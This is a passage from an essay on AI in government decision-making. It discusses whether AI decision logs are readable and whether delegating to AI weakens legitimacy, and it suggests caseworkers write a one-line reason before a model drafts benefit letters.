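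Caputo was also more guarded in an earlier paper on delegating governance itself to AI, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025). He warned that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests, and that delegation can weaken a government's legitimacy. A log helps with this only if someone can read it, which is likely for a benefits rule and much less likely for a large model.

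Officials who let software write their reasons may also understand their cases less well. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, observes that having to justify a decision to a resident or a manager sharpens an official's understanding of the case. Monge goes too far in saying that the law still requires an official to answer for each benefit decision, since European law lets governments authorise fully automated ones and Canada permits them at its lower impact levels. But agencies that do use caseworkers could easily apply the point about justification by having the caseworker write a one-line reason first and letting the model draft the letter from it. If the only reason she could give was that the software had recommended refusal, she would know that she hadn't yet decided the claim.
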